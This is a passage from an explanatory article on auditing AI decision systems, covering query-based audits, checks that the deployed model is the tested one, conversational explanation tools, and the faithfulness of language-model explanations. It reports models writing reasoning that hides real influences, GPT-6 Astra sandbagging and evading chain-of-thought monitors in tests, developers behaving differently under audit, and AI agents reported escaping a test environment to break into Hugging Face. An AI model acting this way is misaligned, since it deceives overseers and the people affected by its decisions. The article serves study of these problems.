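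A directed search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how common the failure is, because the auditor went looking for unusual cases. If a search finds a disabled applicant whom the model refuses for no good reason, the auditor should then test a random sample of disabled applicants to estimate how many others are affected.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even a flawless test applies only to the model the auditor tested. The lender may have updated its model since then, or supplied a version it doesn't use for real applications. A developer could also make a system behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use.

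The most direct check is to compare the tested model's outputs with the lender's real decisions. The auditor collects applications that the lender has already decided, preferably from the applicants themselves, and runs them through the model. A credit model that always gives the same output for the same input should reproduce every decision, apart from any that staff overruled. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the lender's decisions would differ.

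Logs can show which version of the model made each decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a company deploying someone else's model usually has the model's logs, settings and standing instructions, even though it doesn't have the weights. A regulator who arrives after an incident usually has only inputs and outputs, and needs the company's cooperation to get anything more. Because the company writes its own logs, an auditor should compare them with real decisions.

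A developer can publish a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the model's weights that reveals nothing about them. The developer then cannot pass off a different model as the one the auditor tested. However, the commitment doesn't prove that the lender is using the tested model on applicants.

Cryptography can supply such proof. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use one to prove that the gap between two groups in a secret model's average output is below a stated limit. Producing the proof took 343 seconds for a neural network with 47 million weights. They estimate that an earlier method would have needed 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with only 62,000 weights.

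The method is fast because it doesn't run the model on individual people. The proof uses only the weights and summary statistics about the groups, such as the difference in their average incomes, so its conclusion is only as reliable as those statistics. The method also covers just a few measures of fairness, and Zhang and colleagues developed it for logistic regression and simple neural networks. For decision trees, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a developer trained a tree under a fairness constraint without revealing the tree or the data.

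Each applicant would also need proof that her own decision came from the model the lender had committed to. Producing such proofs is still slow for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the 2,000 runs in the lending example one after another would take about three weeks.

A cruder option for customers of language-model services is to compare a service's answers statistically with those of the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might supply instead, including a smaller model or a compressed copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers dishonest services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several existing tests can wrongly report a change of model when an honest provider has only changed its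 settings. Many of these tests also require a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have when the developer keeps it secret.

Auditors can avoid some of these difficulties by querying the live service through ordinary accounts, so that the developer doesn't know which queries are tests. This may break the provider's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. It also recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

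### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than queries. Queries can't rule out failures, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. A model may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal processing remains biased. Documents about training help auditors decide which groups to test first, for example by showing that the people who supplied the training examples were unrepresentative.

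Cen and Alur pointed out that queries carry fewer risks for the developer than deeper access, but they left open when an auditor needs more than queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) helped answer that question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the audited model's internal state they could use.

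The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, using 1,650 small models with five inputs each. For all but the smallest auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the internal state reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from outputs alone. The audited models were tiny and artificial, but the same reasoning applies to large ones. A regulator comparing approval rates should push for a large random sample and reliable data about ethnicity before it asks for the weights.

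The second task was to detect cheating. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's output for a different applicant, chosen to make the false answer look plausible. Auditors who received only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they made. With full access, an auditor shown one honest and one false answer would have picked out the false one about 70% of the time on average. Deeper access helps a lot when the auditor doesn't trust the developer, but auditors in this experiment still missed many false answers.

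In the third task, the auditors had to detect lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 100 examples and one layer of activations slightly outperformed one with 3,000 examples and no activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. For some of these other kinds, more access made detection worse.

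Queries are enough to measure a gap between groups if the developer answers honestly, but Casper and colleagues are right that they are not enough when failures are hidden or the developer is dishonest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) agrees with them about tests of dangerous abilities, where the aim is to find rare behaviour among a vast number of possible inputs.

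Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to get secure access to internal information, with more access for audits meant to provide more confidence. They define four levels of assurance and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Companies still largely decide how much access auditors get. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the access that Cen and Alur consider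 the minimum.

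## Asking in conversation, with answers computed from the model

Finding a counterfactual or comparing approval rates usually means writing code, which few applicants or community groups can do. Tools with buttons and sliders, such as Google's What-If Tool, let a user edit one person's data and see the model's new output without code. But the user still has to know which analysis answers her question and where to find it. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked five people with healthcare backgrounds to use a dashboard of this kind to find the input that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. All five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients, which the dashboard showed in a neighbouring panel.

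Another approach is to let people type their questions. A language model works out which calculation a question calls for, and ordinary software runs that calculation on the model under investigation. The answer comes from the calculation because a language model's own explanations can be wrong. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a language model made predictions on 20 small datasets and stated the rule it was using. On four of the datasets, the predictions largely fitted the data but the stated rule did not.

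### How TalkToModel answers a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built an early system of this kind, and later ones measure themselves against it. In their example, a model predicts diabetes from eight inputs, including age, glucose and body-mass index (BMI). A user asks what it predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen to those predictions if BMI went up by 10. TalkToModel handles this in three steps:

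1. A language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language with 24 operations. In simplified form, the query is: keep the patients whose age is above 30, predict, add 10 to each patient's BMI, predict again.
2. Software runs these operations on the patient records and the diabetes model.
3. Software puts the results into a fixed sentence that a programmer wrote in advance for each operation.

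The reply is that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the patients over 30, and would predict it for 69.9% of them if their BMI were 10 higher.

The user can then ask how important BMI is for "the over thirty group", because one of the operations retrieves the last group mentioned. BMI has an average importance rank of 2.86 among the eight inputs (95% confidence interval 2.69 to 3.04). She can also ask where the model goes wrong. One pattern in the reply has an error rate of 100%, but the reply also shows that only two patients fit it, so she can safely ignore it.

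The rise from 53.2% to 69.9% describes how the diabetes model behaves, not what would happen to patients. For someone 1.70 metres tall, 10 points of BMI is about 29 kilograms. A patient who gained that much would probably see her glucose and blood pressure change too, but the query changes only BMI. Some of the altered records may also be unlike any patient in the training data. A doctor can use the answer to check whether the model's predictions move in a sensible direction when BMI changes, but not to tell a patient her risk.

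TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods so the user doesn't have to. When a question calls for a feature attribution, the software calculates several, using LIME and SHAP. For each one, it makes small random changes to the top-ranked inputs and measures how much the model's output changes. It keeps the attribution whose top inputs change the output most. This doesn't test whether raising those inputs would raise or lower the output, so the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP remains.

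### Where the translation fails

The translator is a language model that Slack and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of automatically generated pairs of questions and queries. The software prevents it from writing anything outside the formal language, so every query is valid, but it may not match the user's question. If the translator turned "over 30" into "under 30", the user would get a correctly computed answer to a question she hadn't asked. TalkToModel's fixed replies begin by restating the group and the change, which gives her some chance to notice the mistake.

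To measure how often translation fails, Slack and colleagues wrote questions about three datasets, had online workers reword them, and kept 536 rewordings. The best translator produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of the questions about German credit data, 66.4% of those about COMPAS, and 76.8% of those about diabetes. It got only 24.1% to 51.2% right when the questions needed a combination of operations that was missing from its training examples.

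### What the user study tested

Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all of whom had at most read about machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool, and "could not determine" was an option.

| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
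|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Trained in machine learning | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |
| Trained in machine learning | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the healthcare workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They and the trained group were about twice as fast with TalkToModel. Mistranslation was apparently rare in this study, perhaps because the questions were simpler than those in the translation test. Slack and colleagues report that the system failed to handle only six of more than 1,000 typed messages.

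This is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the task. The questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, had known answers, and the model had only eight inputs. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' errors with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for a single prediction, because answering them took several steps. Much of the benefit therefore came from not having to hunt for the right panel. The researchers also supplied the questions, whereas a community group has to think of its own. Nobody in the study had to judge whether the model was fair or whether anyone should use it.

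Slack and colleagues checked their formal language against a question bank that Liao, Gruen and Miller had compiled from interviews with designers of AI products. The language can express 30 of the bank's 31 standard questions, which cover a model's data, output, accuracy, reasons and what-ifs. But this count leaves out the bank's questions about the social setting, such as what results other people have had with the system. Members of the public ask many such questions, as Schmude's participants did, and software that only has the model and its data can't answer most of them.

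### Current language models as the interface

Newer systems use a general-purpose language model instead of a specially trained translator. The developer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each, and it picks the functions and fills in details such as the patient number. Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, tested four language models this way on questions about a building's energy consumption. The best chose exactly the right functions and details for 94% of the questions in one set of 100 and 93% in another. The other three scored between 74% and 91%.

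Krjutškov and colleagues compare their 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%. The two figures come from different questions, data and functions, so we can't tell how much of the gain is real progress. Their user study had only three participants, all energy specialists. They answered every question correctly with the new system and 93% correctly with a dashboard, but they used the dashboard first, so practice may have improved their scores on the new system.

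Barbu and colleagues ran a tougher test with a model that predicts heart disease. Their 343 requests included 97 that the system should not have answered with a calculation, for example because the user hadn't said which patient she meant. The best of six language models handled 89.8% of all the requests correctly and the worst 72.0%. The gaps were wider on the difficult ones:

- When a necessary detail was missing, the language models responded correctly 50% to 91% of the time.
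- When the user asked for something the system couldn't do, the range was 64% to 92%.
- When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, it was 13% to 87%.

Two of the language models sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A doctor who didn't notice could mistake another patient's result for her own patient's. Some models also treated questions about treatment or prognosis as requests for data and ran several explanations of the prediction, when they should have declined. For their user study, Barbu and colleagues chose a language model for its speed and reliability, although it had handled only two of the 15 conflicting requests correctly.

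Their system does have a strong safeguard against invented results. The language model writes down which functions it will call and what it is about to do, and the user sees both. Software then runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. Because the language model never receives the results, it can't misquote a number, and the patients' records stay on the hospital's own computers. But it also can't help a user who asks what a surprising result means.

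Using the chat, four of the five participants correctly named the most important input for a single patient, which no one had managed with the dashboard. But when asked what kind of model was making the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the chat. The three participants who gave interviews all wanted a tool that combined the chat with a dashboard.

### What free text adds and what it costs

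Other systems let the language model see the results and write the reply. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to make computed explanations accessible to people without technical training. The language model can define a term, adjust to what the reader already knows and connect one answer with the next, none of which a template does well.

A programmer can check a template once and rely on it for every user, but a language model writes new text each time, which nobody has checked in advance. It may misstate a figure or draw a conclusion that the calculation doesn't support. Fluent text may also make people trust a model too much.

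*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested for this effect in an experiment with 306 people. The participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the advice, while others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard, a chat with buttons and scripted replies, or a free-text chat run by GPT-4.

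When participants were right at first and the model was wrong, every kind of explanation made them more likely to give up their correct answer. People who saw no explanations kept it 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the scripted chat and 11% with GPT-4. The effect was significantly larger with GPT-4 than with the dashboard, but the difference between GPT-4 and the scripted chat could be due to chance.

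He and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group understood the importance of the inputs significantly worse than the groups with other explanations. They measured this indirectly, by asking participants which three inputs had most influenced their own decision and comparing the answers with SHAP's ranking. Participants in the GPT-4 group also typed their questions instead of choosing from a menu, so the difference could come from the free-form questions, the free-form replies, or both. Still, the finding gives developers good reason to keep the computed result visible next to any text that a language model writes about it.

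### Reading too much into an explanation

An accurate answer can still mislead a reader who thinks it answers a different question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Each studied the case of Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit failed because a neural network with six inputs scored him 31, below the required 50.

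The participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed fixed. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When Xuan and colleagues asked about something an explanation didn't show, participants usually didn't notice that it was missing and worked out an answer from their own assumptions.

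| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An input that counted against Alex should go up | 4 of 9 | The attribution describes his current score, not the effect of a change |
| Counterfactual | The inputs it changes mattered most to his score | 7 of 9 | It gives the smallest sufficient change, not each input's contribution |
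| Curves | The input with the most striking curve mattered most | 9 of 9 | The curve shows what changes would do, not what his current value contributed |
| Curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 | Inputs can interact, so another applicant's curve may look different |

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because using them correctly depends on details that they leave out.

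Giving participants more information did not reliably help them. Xuan and colleagues next showed them all three explanations side by side, which together contained the answer to every question. Participants tended to stick with their favourite explanation and took any agreement between explanations as confirmation. One participant had ranked the inputs from the curves, found a similar ranking in the attribution, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank them.

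Participants then tried an ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation. They got the correct information, but several kept their misreading of the original explanation because they were never told it was wrong.

### How Explanation Navigator corrects the reader

Xuan and colleagues designed Explanation Navigator to deal with the misreading first. Suppose a user is looking at the curves and asks which input is most important. The system then goes through four steps:

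1. It identifies what she wants to know, in this case the ranking of inputs for this score.
2. It compares this with a written entry about the curves, which records their purpose, how the software produces them and what they can't show.
3. It explains that the curves can't rank the inputs, because each one varies a single input and doesn't measure how much the current value contributed.
4. It displays an attribution and explains why that suits her question better.

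If the explanation on screen already contains the answer, the system answers from it directly. The language model, GPT-5.1, chooses the calculation and writes the reply, while separate software produces the numbers and charts.

Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people. Each saw either attributions or curves for two sample applicants. One group saw the explanations with a short note, another could also chat with a version of the system that stopped after the third step, and the last used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions, without the chat, about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

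| Condition | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that only states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the other four questions. They would have done worse on those if they had raised these scores simply by answering "cannot tell" more often. With attributions, accuracy on the four questions was 67.6% for people who saw only the note and 80.4% for those who used the full system.

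Practice probably explains part of the improvement. The instructions told both chat groups to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, which was what the test measured, and the group without a chat got no such exercise. The comparison between the two chat groups is more convincing, because they asked a similar number of questions. Offering a second explanation that does answer the question seems to help people remember what the first can't do. No group got the second explanation without the statement of limits, so the evidence that both parts are necessary comes mainly from the nine interviews.

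Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. When Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions, they found that the system's language model had chosen an appropriate calculation for 83. That check did not cover the wording of the model's replies, which could also contain errors.

### How to judge such an interface

A non-specialist can test most of what matters by typing a few questions to which she knows the proper response.

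- **Does it show the query it ran?** Ask about a group with two conditions, such as applicants over 30 who have missed a payment. Both conditions should appear on the screen with the result.
- **Do the numbers come from the model?** Ask for the same prediction in two different wordings. The figures should be identical.
- **Does it state uncertainty?** A percentage should come with the number of cases behind it, and with a margin of error if those cases are a sample.
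- **Does it ask for missing details?** Ask why "this applicant" was refused before naming one. An interface that answers anyway has picked someone.
- **Does it refuse what it can't compute?** Ask whether the model is fair. It should decline to give a verdict, though it could offer approval rates by group.
- **Does it correct a misreading?** While looking at an attribution, ask whether raising one of the inputs would help. It should rerun the model with that input raised instead of reading the answer off the attribution.
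- **Who chose the operations?** A lender that supplies the interface can leave out comparisons by ethnicity or district, and users may never notice. A regulator should ask for the complete list of operations, and for query access to the model so that its own staff can recompute some of the answers.

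## Asking a language model to explain itself

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, whereas someone has to build an interface that computes its answers. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model advises against interviewing Aisha Khan. When the employer asks why, the model replies that it considered only experience and that her four years were too few. This explanation is easy to get and to understand, but it may be false.

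### Why the reply is not a record

When the employer asks "Why?", the software adds the question to the text so far and runs the model again, just as it did to produce the recommendation. No step looks up what the model computed the first time. Within one conversation, the software usually keeps some of the earlier activations, which can influence the explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation is consistent with them. If Khan pastes the recommendation into a new conversation, the model has only the text to go on.

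A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model partly used memorised patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, and left the patterns out. Specific, confident false statements like this in an explanation are called *confabulations*. Because carrying is a valid way to add, nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the explanation.

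### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Models trained to produce long chains of thought are called reasoning models. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model calculates the answer from an input that includes these steps.

But a model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes out, and those steps may leave out something that mattered. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly gives the third side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the sum without mentioning the change. Anyone following the written steps would get 33 instead of 30, so some of the work must have happened outside the text. A reader can catch this kind of mismatch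 without access to the model.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and other work finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of how it made a judgement it could make at once, such as whether a résumé looks promising.

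Searching a model's reasoning for prejudice also does not reliably reveal prejudiced decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers (below 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

### Changing only the name

An explanation usually implies something about how the model would answer a slightly different question, and a non-specialist can check this. In Khan's case, the test has five steps.

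1. **Write down what the explanation predicts.** If only experience counted, the same résumé under the name Anna Clarke should get the same recommendation. With eight years of experience instead of four, it should do better.
2. **Change one thing.** Replace the name everywhere it appears and leave the rest of the résumé and the instructions alone.
3. **Start a new conversation.** Otherwise the first recommendation is part of the input and may influence the second.
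4. **Repeat both versions.** *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive.
5. **Compare the results with the prediction.**

Suppose the model recommends an interview for Khan in 9 of 20 runs and for Clarke in 18 of 20. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The name made a difference, and the statement that only experience counted was false. If doubling Khan's experience then leaves the result at about 9 in 20, the stated reason was wrong too.

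*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts the possible results into four cases:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | Faithful | Hidden influence |
| Changing the factor does not change the decision | False reason | Faithful |

Even if changing the name doesn't change Khan's result, the name could still matter for other candidates, especially borderline ones. Detecting a small average effect requires testing many applications, each under two names. Khan also needs the model the employer used and the instructions the employer gave it, which rejected candidates rarely have. The test is much easier to run on a public chatbot.

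Some explanations, such as "I considered the application as a whole", are too vague to test. It is then better to ask the model what would have changed its answer, make that change, and see whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at naming changes that reversed their decisions. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale produced smaller changes, closer to the ones people would choose, but those changes were less likely to reverse the decision.

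### How well explanations predict answers

This test comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). It measures what they call *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to changed questions. The idea was older, but they were the first to apply it to free-text explanations.

In one example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answers yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, it answers no. The explanation misleads the reader about GPT-4, even though its facts about Morocco are correct.

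Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then worked out what answer the explanation implied, or marked the question as unpredictable. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, their predictions matched the model's actual answers about 80% of the time. Reasoning written before the answer did not lead to clearly better predictions than explanations given afterwards. For GPT-4, predictions matched 81.1% of the time with reasoning written before the answer and 83.9% with explanations given afterwards.

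Chen and colleagues also asked people how convincing the explanations were. The ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.01 to 0.02) with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers. In this study, readers could not have judged how faithful an explanation was by how sensible and well argued it seemed.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have guessed correctly with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made that comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share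 of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and scores 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining error came from randomness in the models' answers. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's usual answers would have scored 78%, while the model's own explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

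Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Scores were highest for predicting diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An asker should trust a model's explanations less when asking about its values than when asking how it uses medical data.

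The predictors in this study were language models, which may get more from an explanation than a layperson would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that also included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can measure how often models disclose an influence by planting one. *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. It then checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the model switches on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

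The best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this would lead to 4.

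These rates are low, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more faithful than other models. Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. The tests are also becoming less informative because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, newer models fall for the hints less often.

Influences that nobody planted are more relevant to Khan. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. It changed one attribute at a time and looked for attributes that affected the models' decisions but that their reasoning seldom cited as a reason. In the hiring test, which used 1,336 applications, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, by about 3 to 5 percentage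 points. The models usually didn't cite gender or race. Testing a single candidate would rarely reveal an effect of this size.

One loan application clearly shows a model's reasoning being written to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions with the same finances, differing only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for one version described the applicant's debt as too high to overlook. For the other, it described the same debt as outweighed by good credit, and the model approved the loan. Across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions. When the religious detail reversed the decision, the reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time.

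An explanation can mention a factor but misrepresent its role in the decision. Explanations from Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, mentioned race far more often than those from the other models, but in loan decisions they tended to describe such details as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these statements as disclosure, although such a statement is false if the detail affected the decision.

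### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Developers also use written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well a person or program reading the reasoning can detect what a model is doing. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

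OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly and the monitors didn't detect it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI has also seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, it concludes that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

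Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work before writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Even if that doesn't happen, the comparison with Sol shows that evidence about one model's written reasoning may not apply to the next.

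### Training models to explain themselves

The disclosure rates describe models that nobody had specially trained to explain their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried such training. They asked three kinds of question:

- What kinds of text produce a given pattern in the model's activations?
- How would the output change if some activations came from a different sentence, for instance one about Rome instead of Paris?
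- Would the answer change without the hint, and to what?

They found the correct answers by experiment and used some of them for training. On the hint question, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer about the original in 83.4% of new cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model trained on the same task, was right in 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without this training was right in 8.9%. On the question about swapped activations, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%, in the same order.

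Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to themselves, meaning that they can use internal information unavailable to others. People, for example, can know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. But in the experiments on activation patterns, closely related models explained the target model about as well as its own trained copy did. The advantage may therefore come from being built alike rather than from privileged access.

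Mayne and colleagues found a smaller advantage without special training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Other apparent self-knowledge is guesswork. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their *temperature*, the setting that controls how random their output is. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model that saw the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

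A model that accurately predicts the effect of removing a known hint might still not disclose an influence that nobody suspects. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on more general questions. The paper's own training used behaviour found largely in real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on many such experiments got better at predicting whether a change would affect their behaviour, including in settings absent from training. Training them to explain the causes in their own words gave mixed results.

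Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can make a change and rerun the model doesn't need the model's prediction. Open-ended explanations would be more useful, because they could reveal causes nobody had thought to test. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's explanations against more rigorous methods. They also warn that better explanations could make people trust models too much, and that a model that understands itself better might be more capable of deception.

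### Questioning people and questioning models

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that opaque models are less of a novelty than they seem, because we can't look inside other people's heads either. We hold people to account by asking for their reasons, changing the assumptions and pointing out contradictions. People confabulate too, often inventing reasons afterwards without realising it. Chater and Myers say questioning people works because we test their answers, and that we should test models' answers too.

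Models are easier to question than people in one respect. A model can judge Khan's application afresh under another name hundreds of times, with no memory of the earlier runs, whereas a manager who has rejected her would remember the application.

But as Chater and Myers acknowledge, we understand other people partly because we resemble them, and this helps us guess which questions to ask. Models can fail in ways that nobody would think to ask about. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model converting code to the programming language MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB requests, but never with two other languages.

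People also have more reason than models do to stand by their explanations. A manager who tells Khan that only experience counts can expect trouble if he then hires someone with less, and he may lose his job if he lies about it. A model faces no such consequences, so the employer that uses it has to bear them. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to act consistently with their own explanations, which might partly make up for the difference.

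We also don't rely on questioning alone when a decision matters. Chater and Myers accept that a person or a model could pass every test of consistency and still be deceiving us. A tribunal hearing Khan's discrimination claim against a human manager would want to see the manager's emails and notes, and how he had treated other candidates with four years of experience.

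## Asking a second model to read the first one's internal state

If a language model rejected Khan, the nearest thing to a manager's notes is the model's activations, thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. Nobody can read these directly. Specialists often use a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects one property from activations, such as whether a text is in French, but they have to build a new probe for every question.

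Two newer tools put activations into ordinary language. An *activation oracle* answers questions about them, while a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes them without a question. Both are language models, so their output can be wrong even when it reads fluently.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to answer a wide range of questions. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model under investigation, known as the *target*. Questioning the target takes four steps:

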